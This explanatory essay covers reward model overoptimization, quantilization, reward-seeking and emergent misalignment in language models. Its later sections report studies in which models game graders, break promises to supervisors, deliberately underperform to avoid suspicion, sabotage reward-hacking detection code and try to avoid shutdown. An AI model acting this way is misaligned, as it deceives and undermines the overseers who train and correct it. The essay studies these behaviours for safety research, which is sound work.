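The values of a and b used here are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 4. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.01 when d is about 4.06, a KL divergence of 16.4, and falls to zero only at d = 11. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve answers and to make them worse. A limit on KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be unsuitable for the other.

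Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a stayed almost constant in reinforcement learning. In the illustration, reducing b from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the peak from 1.01 to 1.48. Gao and colleagues suggest that b mostly reflects answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

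A KL penalty did not raise the policy's reference score at any given KL divergence. It only stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Developers can also use the formula to estimate what they gain by retraining the evaluator on the policy's new answers. If they divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and retrain before each one, the final gain increases by b d log k. At the illustrative peak, four stages would add 1.4, and each further doubling of the number of stages would add 0.7. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same after every retraining, which the experiment did not test.

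The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, which train directly on preference pairs. GPT-4's preferences served as the reference.

More training data for the evaluator helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reference model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

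√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. When data are the bottleneck, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, increase this quantity by only 40%. A curve based on √(log M) fitted the measured peaks well, though for the smallest reward models log M fitted almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers, but did not train a policy.

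### Evaluators that write out their judgments

The reward models in these experiments output a number. Many current evaluators are instead language models that write a judgment, sometimes after reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared such judges in creative writing, where no program can check the answer. All the models were Qwen3, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. The reference was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on readers' votes on stories posted to Reddit. It agreed with 79% of the votes on stories it had not trained on.

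Half of the judges gave only a verdict, A or B, and had learned by imitating the reference judge's choices. The other half reasoned first and had learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the reference judge's choice. Each policy then wrote pairs of stories, a judge picked the better story in each pair, and the policy trained on those choices. The policies could already write, so only the last stage of their training used verdicts alone.

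At every size, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But training with answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight comparisons that matched judge and policy sizes. On average, the best result for policies trained with answer-only judges was 126 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons.

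Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. One reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of the test stories after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

Making the judge larger helped even when it was already larger than the policy. In a formula fitted to the 16 main runs, doubling the judge's size added 136 Elo points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

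The two groups of judges also learned in different ways, so the comparison does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies. The reference was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may have shared preferences with the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the answer-only runs in 42 pairs, too few to settle the matter. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one answer-only run, 94% of the stories in the policy's highest-rated set began with the same line.

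### Why an accurate evaluator can teach badly

An evaluator's accuracy measures how often it ranks two answers correctly. A policy gradient also depends on how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this difference through the variance of the evaluator's scores on the policy's own answers.

A policy gradient hardly changes a policy whose likely answers all score close to the average, even if the evaluator ranks every answer correctly. Similarly, suppose a marker gives every sensible essay between 50 and 52 out of 100 and reserves the rest of the scale for nonsense and masterpieces. A student who always writes sensible essays gets almost the same mark each time and learns very little about which habits to keep.

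Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, the minimum time in their bound becomes ten times as long. The bound holds no matter how accurate the evaluator is. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate evaluator is always the best choice, because the answer picked depends only on how the evaluator ranks the candidates.

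Experiments testing the theory used a large reward model as the reference and trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model that had already learned from examples, against several evaluators with the same overall scale. One evaluator ranked answers exactly as the reference did but gave them scores that were closer together. It improved the policy more slowly than evaluators that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect evaluator even improved the policy more than the reference itself did. With longer training, though, policies trained on imperfect evaluators stopped improving sooner, and their reference scores sometimes fell. The variance of an evaluator's scores determined how fast the policy improved early on, but accuracy mattered more for how far training could safely go.

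How much an evaluator's scores vary also depends on the policy it scores. A test that only experts can pass separates experts from one another but gives every beginner the same score. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that different evaluators worked best for different language models. The same dependence could contribute to the results for written judgments, but Raychev and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

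### Would a strong enough evaluator end the problem?

One optimistic argument is that exploitation is a temporary problem. It has four premises: evaluators make fewer errors as they improve, fewer errors leave less to exploit, developers can keep the evaluator ahead of the policy, and the evaluator scores what people actually want. If all four are true, a strong enough evaluator makes further optimization safe.

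There is good evidence that evaluators improve. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delayed the decline, and Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally trained better policies. But if gains grow with the square root of the logarithm of the data, improvement will be slow, and developers can expect better evaluators for a long time without reaching one that is free of errors.

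Reducing an evaluator's errors may not reduce exploitation, because optimization concentrates on the errors that remain. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes simulated evaluators that scored answers correctly except for the 5% they scored highest. Such an evaluator would look excellent on a random sample. But a set of 50 answers has a 92% chance of including at least one from the faulty 5%, and best-of-n sampling then picks it. From about n = 50, a method that chose less greedily got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n sampling.

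Training with a KL penalty amplifies errors in a similar way. If the evaluator overestimates an answer's score by e, the optimal policy under a penalty of strength b multiplies that answer's odds against a correctly scored one by exp(e/b). An overestimate of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.7 when b is 0.5, and by 22,000 when b is 0.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the effect of an evaluator's errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

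Developers can respond by making the evaluator cautious. An evaluator may be accurate only on typical answers, so *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts points from answers that look unusual. This reduces the advantage of unusual answers that exploit the evaluator's errors, but it can also lower the scores of unusual answers that are better.

Evidence is mixed on whether the evaluator must stay more capable than the policy to limit exploitation. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the evaluator more. The two policies' reference scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and reference. Raychev and colleagues, however, used a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the largest policy reached its best reference rating at about step 130 and then declined,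 while the two smallest were still near their best at about step 460. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator, which theirs could not.

The weakest premise is that the evaluator scores what people want. Gao and colleagues treated their large reward model as correct by definition, so a policy could not have exploited a perfect copy of it. But a perfect copy of human judges would still approve persuasive mistakes, and a grader that applied an incomplete rubric perfectly would still miss what the rubric omits. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a single score cannot represent many human aims without some loss, because very different answers can receive the same score.

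Joar Skalse and others call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They proved in 2022, as Aouad and colleagues summarize, that except in trivial cases an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. A chess program's score meets this condition when the program's only aim is to win and the score is the result of the game. An evaluator of essays or advice is unlikely to meet it. So although better evaluators make more optimization useful, developers still need a way to limit it for most tasks.

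### Keeping only the top fraction

Quantilization builds such a limit into the choice of outputs. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, whose *New paper* (2015) describes it. The method starts from a base distribution, such as the actions an imitator would take, ranks them by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q and picks at random among those. With q = 1 this is plain imitation, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a search for the highest-scoring action the imitator could take.

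Keeping only the top fraction q of actions makes each one at most 1/q times as likely as before. If an imitator does something harmful once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% does it at most once in 1,000, however highly the evaluator scores it. Expected harm also grows by at most a factor of 1/q, provided no action's harm is negative. In the earlier example of a checker fooled by a certain phrase, eight rounds of training on verdicts raised the share of answers containing the phrase from 0.1% to 94%, whereas this quantilizer would use it in at most 1% of its answers.

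Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely, but MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense. Training repeatedly on approved answers removes the limit, because each round can multiply an answer's probability again.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the resulting guarantee. If the proxy never underrates an action, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q, where k is the average harm from the demonstrators' actions that is left out of the proxy score.

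Suppose the demonstrators' average proxy score is 50 and k is 1. Imitation guarantees a true performance of 50 − 1 = 49. If the top 10% of actions have an average proxy score of 80, choosing among them guarantees 80 − 10 = 70. If the top 1% average 90, the guarantee is 90 − 100 = −10. The best choice here lies between imitation and full optimization, but finding it requires some idea of k. Carey shows that if the proxy can underrate actions without limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

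Carey tested quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, on two control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a flawed proxy score. In one task, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although its real task was to move forward without falling. Reinforcement learning on the proxy made it lean until it fell. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks. They did clearly better than imitating all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one that met the conditions of the guarantee. The quantilizers had learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal choice.

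The method is also only as safe as its base distribution, and its protection weakens on long tasks. An agent that keeps the top 10% of actions separately at each of 20 steps can make a harmful sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was for the imitator. Ranking whole plans restores the tenfold limit, but the agent then needs a base distribution over complete plans and enough examples of them for the top tenth to include good ones.

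## When a policy learns to aim at the evaluator itself

A policy can exploit its evaluator without representing it. In the earlier example of a checker that accepted any answer with a certain phrase, training made the phrase common because answers containing it passed. A capable language model can also work out what an evaluator probably checks and write its answer to suit, because its pretraining text describes how developers train and test such models. *Reward-seeking* means choosing actions based on what the policy believes its evaluator rewards. Words such as "belief" and "motive" are shorthand here. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" for high-level features inside a model that affect what it writes, without claiming that the model feels anything.

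Suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests. A model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" is reward hacking, but it may do so without thinking about what the tests are for. A model that writes a correct program because the user asked for one also gets a high score, but only as a side effect. A reward-seeking model tries to predict what the tests check. If the tests are thorough, it writes a correct program, and if they have a gap, it may use the gap. Reward-seeking is therefore a motive for reward hacking rather than the behavior itself, and a reward-seeker may go a long time without cheating.

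*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the situation. A model might try to work out what a grader will reward on programming tasks that resemble its training, but not in ordinary conversation. Some reward-seekers might pursue a high score for its own sake, and others for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to themselves. The definition covers both kinds because they would behave alike while an evaluator is present.

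Large models already show signs of reward-seeking. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data about a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model gave the answer the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues picked that example for its clarity, but they also ran a more systematic set of tests for reward-seeking on two versions of o3, both without safety training. The models mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their written reasoning and aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that agents in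 a security test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored.

### The case for expecting it, and the objections

Most habits that earn a high score do so only in certain tasks, as running to the right does in CoinRun. Working out what the evaluator rewards can help in nearly any task, so varied training would reinforce it repeatedly. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that thinking about the evaluator affects scores in practice. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

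Once reward-seeking exists, it may also be hard to train away. The usual remedy for a policy that follows the wrong feature is to add cases where following that feature and following the right one lead to different behavior, as researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. This works because the policy scores badly on those cases. But a reward-seeker that predicts its evaluator correctly will score well on them, so training on the verdicts will not discourage reward-seeking.

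Alex Turner made the best-known objection in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In the policy gradient, reward only sets the size and sign of a change to the parameters, so a policy doesn't necessarily receive or pursue it. Training strengthens whatever produced the output, and if that had nothing to do with reward, there is no reason to expect the policy to start wanting reward. Michie's matchboxes, for example, learned to play tic-tac-toe well, but nothing in the beads represents winning or reward.

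Turner's argument shows that a policy can do what was rewarded without seeking reward, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking can't develop. It is most convincing for agents that start from random parameters and have no concept of an evaluator. A language model already has that concept from pretraining. If it sometimes reasons about graders while attempting a task, and those attempts score better, training will reinforce the reasoning. Whether reward-seeking develops therefore depends partly on how often the model reasons this way when reinforcement learning begins.

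It is also doubtful that thinking about the evaluator helps in nearly every task. It takes extra words, which lowers the score if training penalizes long answers, and it works only if the model can guess what the evaluator checks. On a routine arithmetic problem with a correct checker, the best way to pass is to do the arithmetic, so thinking about the checker helps little.

Varied training also favours strategies other than reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an essay about when reward-seeking should emerge, notes that arithmetic also transfers to many tasks. Reading the question carefully and checking one's work do too. Variety pushes a policy to learn general strategies, and the intended ones may be general enough.

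If the evaluator's verdicts always match what the developers want, training favors neither a reward-seeker nor a model with the intended motive. Which one results then depends largely on the starting policy, as it did in Geodesic's simulations of motives that earn equal scores. Reward-seeking gains a clear advantage only where it scores better, such as on tasks where a flawed evaluator rewards cheating, or on difficult or unfamiliar tasks where having learned what the evaluator checks helps a model improve faster.

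### Reward-seeking and task skills in competition

*Physics of RL* models this competition with simple mathematics. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and each kind of attempt has its own success rate, which rises with practice. Both rates can eventually reach the same level, so reward-seeking has no advantage in the long run. But while one kind succeeds more often, training makes it more common, which also gives it more practice.

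A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how improving task skills can stop reasoning about reward from spreading. Suppose a policy reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts at one task, and half of those attempts succeed, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that the log-odds of reasoning about reward (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) rise at a rate equal to the gap between the two success rates. Practice raises the log-odds of success without such reasoning by 1 per unit of time, while the success rate with it stays at one half. The two success rates are equal after 2.2 units of time. By then, the odds of reasoning about reward have grown by a factor of only 5/3, so it appears in 1.7% of attempts, and it then declines.

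If the same amount of training is divided among ten unrelated tasks, each task skill gets a tenth of the practice and improves a tenth as fast. The habit of reasoning about reward still gains from all ten if it carries over completely from one task to another. By the time the task skills catch up, its odds have grown by a factor of (5/3)^10, or about 165, and it appears in more than 60% of attempts. In practice that share would probably be even higher, because the habit's success rate would also have risen.

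The essay's full model lets skills transfer between tasks too. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant because it starts out more successful and task skills improve slowly, or because its own success rate rises much faster. With many environments, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant, and the relationship between its starting probability and the number required is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with environments that differed from one another gave a similar result, provided that reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as task skills.

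The argument depends mostly on those conditions. The model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a policy that reasons about reward. *Physics of RL* calls this unrealistic, and in one respect correcting it would favour reward-seeking, which could then draw on ordinary skills. But a commenter objects that if reward-seeking adds a layer on top of ordinary skill, the extra layer is a disadvantage, and improving the skill directly would work better. Only measurements on real models can show how much skill transfers and how large the disadvantage is.

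Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure such influences. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It would be useful to know, for example, whether a trait spreads because it raises scores or only because it accompanies something else that does.

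In the simplest case, a policy retrains on its own approved answers. If 10% of its answers mention the grader and 60% of those pass, compared with 40% of the rest, the overall pass rate is 42%. After one round, the share of answers that mention the grader rises to 0.10 × 0.60/0.42, or about 14%. The share would rise by the same amount if mentioning the grader had no effect on the verdict and was just more common in careful answers. In that case, discouraging the mentions would not affect the carefulness that caused the higher pass rate.

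The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Van der Weij and colleagues confirmed the framework in experiments with different training pipelines and models. Its prediction agrees with *Physics of RL*, but that agreement is not evidence that production training meets the assumptions behind either account.

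### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because a reward-seeker and a model with the intended motive give the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. A model can also act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, so reading its reasoning is not enough to detect reward-seeking. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of unwritten awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

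Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the model's behaviour depends on those beliefs, it should change when they do. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works poorly. OpenAI notes that models can distrust such claims, and in one trial GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred.

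The researchers therefore taught the beliefs by further training. A language model wrote sets of about 4,600 documents (ten million tokens per set), including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents were set in a world where, for instance, OpenAI's graders give higher scores to code with double quotation marks. The tested model then learned to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. The documents described what graders reward but never showed a model acting on it, because the tested model might then have simply copied the behaviour.

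Early trials with documents about only one authority failed. A model that read that European law required a certain style sometimes concluded that OpenAI's leaders must want it too. Likewise, a model might adopt the grader's preferred style because it assumed that users shared the preference. Højmark and colleagues dealt with this by always setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants double quotation marks and users want single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

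gap = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double)

where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds allows comparisons between habits that start at different rates. A style that already appears in 95% of programs can rise by only five percentage points, but its log-odds can still rise a great deal.

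To check the method, Højmark and colleagues made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained each to please a different authority. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each version favoured. For example, the version trained to please the grader changed its use of one coding style by 81 percentage points depending on whether the grader or users preferred it. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version learned its role less well, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

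### What happened during o3's training

They then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved from early to late in one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results describe unfinished versions of o3, not the released product. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover every pair of authorities, three coding styles and both directions.

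Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on programming exercises that required the model to act as an agent. Preferences in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, those preferences should have strengthened too, so that explanation is less likely. None of the other explanations the researchers examined, including longer reasoning, accounted for the result.

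Choosing quotation marks to please a grader does no harm, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

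| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The difference in belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. In one case, the late version wrote in its reasoning that OpenAI's leaders treat any broken commitment as a serious failure, but it still decided to promise and then use the tool, because the tests would otherwise fail.

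The late version broke 87% of its promises after reading documents that said OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% after reading documents that said the grader wanted it. It had broken promises almost as often before reading any of the documents, so the 87% is not evidence that they taught it to do so. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator. If a model is honest mainly because it believes that graders reward honesty, a good result on an honesty test is weak evidence of what it will do when it believes otherwise.

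The experiment gives good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this run, but it can't show which feature of the training caused the growth. Flawed graders are one possible cause. Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that others had trained by reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tests. Learning to cheat made both models follow the grader more. Averaged over conflicts between the grader and the other authorities, the effect of the grader's preference on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

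### A model in which the effect did not appear

In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that the finding did not replicate on Olmo 3. Ai2, the nonprofit that develops Olmo 3, publishes versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning against checkers, so outsiders can compare them.

A single negative result on a different model doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it does show that reinforcement learning against a checker need not produce a measurable increase. One possible explanation is that Olmo 3, a smaller model, is less able to reason about how developers train it. Its training may also have been shorter or less varied, or its checkers may have offered fewer chances to gain by cheating, which would have made reward-seeking less useful.

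Earlier training also matters. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* explains that the main versions of the model learned from the outputs of other leading models before this last stage. Copying finished reasoning may have left Olmo 3 already able to do many of the tasks, which in *Physics of RL* makes reward-seeking less likely to win. Finally, the documents may not have changed its beliefs strongly enough. Even in the original study, models often failed to recall the documents in some environments, and if a model doesn't recall what its grader wants, it will appear not to care.

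Olmo's other versions could help separate these explanations. The "RL Zero" models start large-scale reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, without the copied reasoning. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later version whose reinforcement learning continued for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. If reward-seeking appeared only in that longer run, the amount of training would be a likely cause.

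### Related motives that are harder to notice

A high score is not the only target that fits the argument for reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that would do well in training because they aim at reward or at something closely connected with it. One is to maximize the reinforcement of each single action. In basic reinforcement learning, what reinforces the action at step t is its return,

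G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, which is the reward for the whole attempt. A policy that cares only about the current action then behaves exactly like one that cares about the whole attempt. If different steps earn separate rewards, the two can come apart.

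Another possible motive is to keep influence over the model's future behaviour, even if that means less reward now. To distinguish the two motives, developers could run what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside a sealed environment and see whether it gives itself the maximum reward. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept it, while a policy that aimed for lasting influence would decline, because accepting would lead the developers to retrain or replace it.

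So developers who find a reward-seeker and train it to pass the test might remove the motive, but they might also produce a model that no longer believes such offers, or one that seeks influence and is harder to catch. For this reason, the essay recommends keeping some reliable measures out of training. The reference scores used to detect reward hacking serve the same purpose. These arguments are about idealized motives, and real models may have a mixture that fits none of them.

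Reward-seeking could be useful when developers use a copy of a model to monitor the model itself. A copy that seeks only a high score for itself gains nothing by hiding the model's misconduct, provided that developers can recognize the misconduct and reward the copy for reporting it. This safeguard fails when the misconduct is too subtle for them to recognize.

### How misconduct spreads

Learning to cheat makes a model follow its grader, and it may also change the model's behaviour in situations unrelated to tests. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Training on either verdicts or examples can cause it.

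In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a signal that meant success. Some runs supplied this information through documents and others through the prompt. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming environments that Anthropic had used in real training and that were open to such cheats. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, although no verdict had rewarded sabotage. Ordinary RLHF afterwards made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

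Imitation can have similar effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on bad medical advice also led to harmful answers on unrelated topics, even in a model with half a billion parameters.

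In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on over a thousand answers that exploited a stated scoring method on small, harmless tasks. For example, a poem might be stuffed with the words a grader was looking for. The models then cheated on new tasks, preferred less knowledgeable graders when they had a choice, and wrote scoring rules that would give themselves high marks. GPT-4.1 also encouraged harmful acts and tried to avoid being shut down. The preference for less knowledgeable graders looks much like reward-seeking, yet these models received no verdicts in this stage of training, so verdicts are not the only way a policy can learn reward-seeking.

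A developer who checks the dataset can remove bad examples before a model learns to imitate them. That safeguard is missing when a policy finds the cheats itself, though MacDiarmid and colleagues made the cheats easier to find by telling the model about them. The experiments used different models, tasks and questions, so the published rates can't show which kind of training spreads misconduct further.

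Some evidence suggests a shared mechanism. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found broad misconduct both after fine-tuning on incorrect answers and after reinforcement learning that rewarded them. It traced much of the effect to internal features associated with morally questionable characters. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore a fine-tuned model's behaviour. This fits the results of Barzdukas and colleagues, in which verdicts on one set of questions selected everything that went with the character of Alice. It also fits OpenAI's later finding that rewarding good conduct in health conversations improved conduct elsewhere.

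### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If misconduct spreads because cheating implies a bad character, it should spread less when cheating doesn't imply one. Betley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on the same insecure code, but with the user in each example asking for insecure code to use in a computer-security class. The model did not become broadly misaligned.

*Inoculation prompting* applies this idea during training. Developers add an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when people use the model. In one demonstration by Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025), every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The instruction already made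 Spanish answers likely, so training did little to make the model speak Spanish without it.

A small calculation shows how permission could limit the spread of cheating. Suppose a model answers as a conscientious assistant 95% of the time and as an unscrupulous one 5% of the time. Without permission, the conscientious assistant cheats in 1% of its answers and the unscrupulous one in 60%. If only cheating passes the tests, 76% of the approved answers come from the unscrupulous assistant, since

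0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.76

If training then shifts the two characters to these shares, the model's rate of cheating without permission rises from 4% to 46%. If the prompt instead permits cheating, and the conscientious assistant therefore cheats half the time, only 6% of the approved answers come from the unscrupulous assistant. Shifting the characters to these new shares would raise the rate of cheating without permission only to 4.5%. The arithmetic is the same whether the approved answers come from the policy or from a dataset, which may be why the method works for both kinds of training.

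MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning, a single line in the prompt presenting reward hacking as acceptable reduced the final level of broader misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated on more than 99% of the vulnerable tasks. The evaluator rewarded the same cheats with or without this line, so its scores alone did not determine how far the misconduct spread.

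Permitting cheating doesn't fix the evaluator, though, and a model that cheats in nearly every attempt has learned little about doing the task properly. Developers also have to know roughly what misconduct to permit. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable generalization. It may also do little against reward-seeking. With permission in the prompt, a model that follows instructions and one that does whatever its grader rewards will both cheat and earn full marks, so developers still can't tell them apart from the verdicts.

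## Solutions that no demonstration contained

A policy that learns from verdicts may find good solutions that nobody showed it, just as it can find cheats. Training on the results of chess games rewards a winning move even if nobody has played it before, whereas training by imitation rewards a policy for predicting what its demonstrators would do, including their mistakes. But an imitator can still become better than the people it copies, and verdicts can improve a policy only under certain conditions. People often overlook both points when they argue that verdicts can make a policy better than any human and imitation cannot.

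### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in human chess games. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from players rated up to 1,300 and a third from players rated up to 1,500. The models started from random parameters and received no verdicts. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to low levels. The first two models played at a rating of about 1,500, well above every player in their data. The third did not outperform its demonstrators.

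The models surpassed their demonstrators only when a setting called temperature was low. At a temperature of 1, a model samples each move with the probability it has learned. Near 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

Suppose three players each know the best move in a different third of positions, and elsewhere choose at random among four moves. Each player finds the best move half the time, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. An imitator of all three gives the best move a probability of

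(1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2

and each of the other three moves a probability of 1/6. If it samples from these probabilities, it is also right half the time. If it always plays the likeliest move, it is always right. In effect, the players vote, and their separate errors cancel out.

Errors that the players share do not cancel out. If two of the three choose the same wrong move, the imitator gives that move a probability of 2/3 and plays it every time. This may be why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. The researchers suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a stronger player who makes random mistakes.

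An imitator can therefore beat all its demonstrators if their errors differ, if good moves are more common than any particular mistake, and if it plays the likeliest move instead of sampling. Such an imitator will not play a brilliant move that hardly any demonstrator would choose. Zhang and colleagues stress that the improvement comes from removing errors and is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts.

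### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, a clear case of a policy that went beyond human examples, learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves (DeepMind, 2017). After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It reached the level of AlphaGo Master, a stronger version, after 21 days and had surpassed every earlier version by day 40. Those versions had all trained on human games before self-play, so the human examples gave them no lasting advantage.

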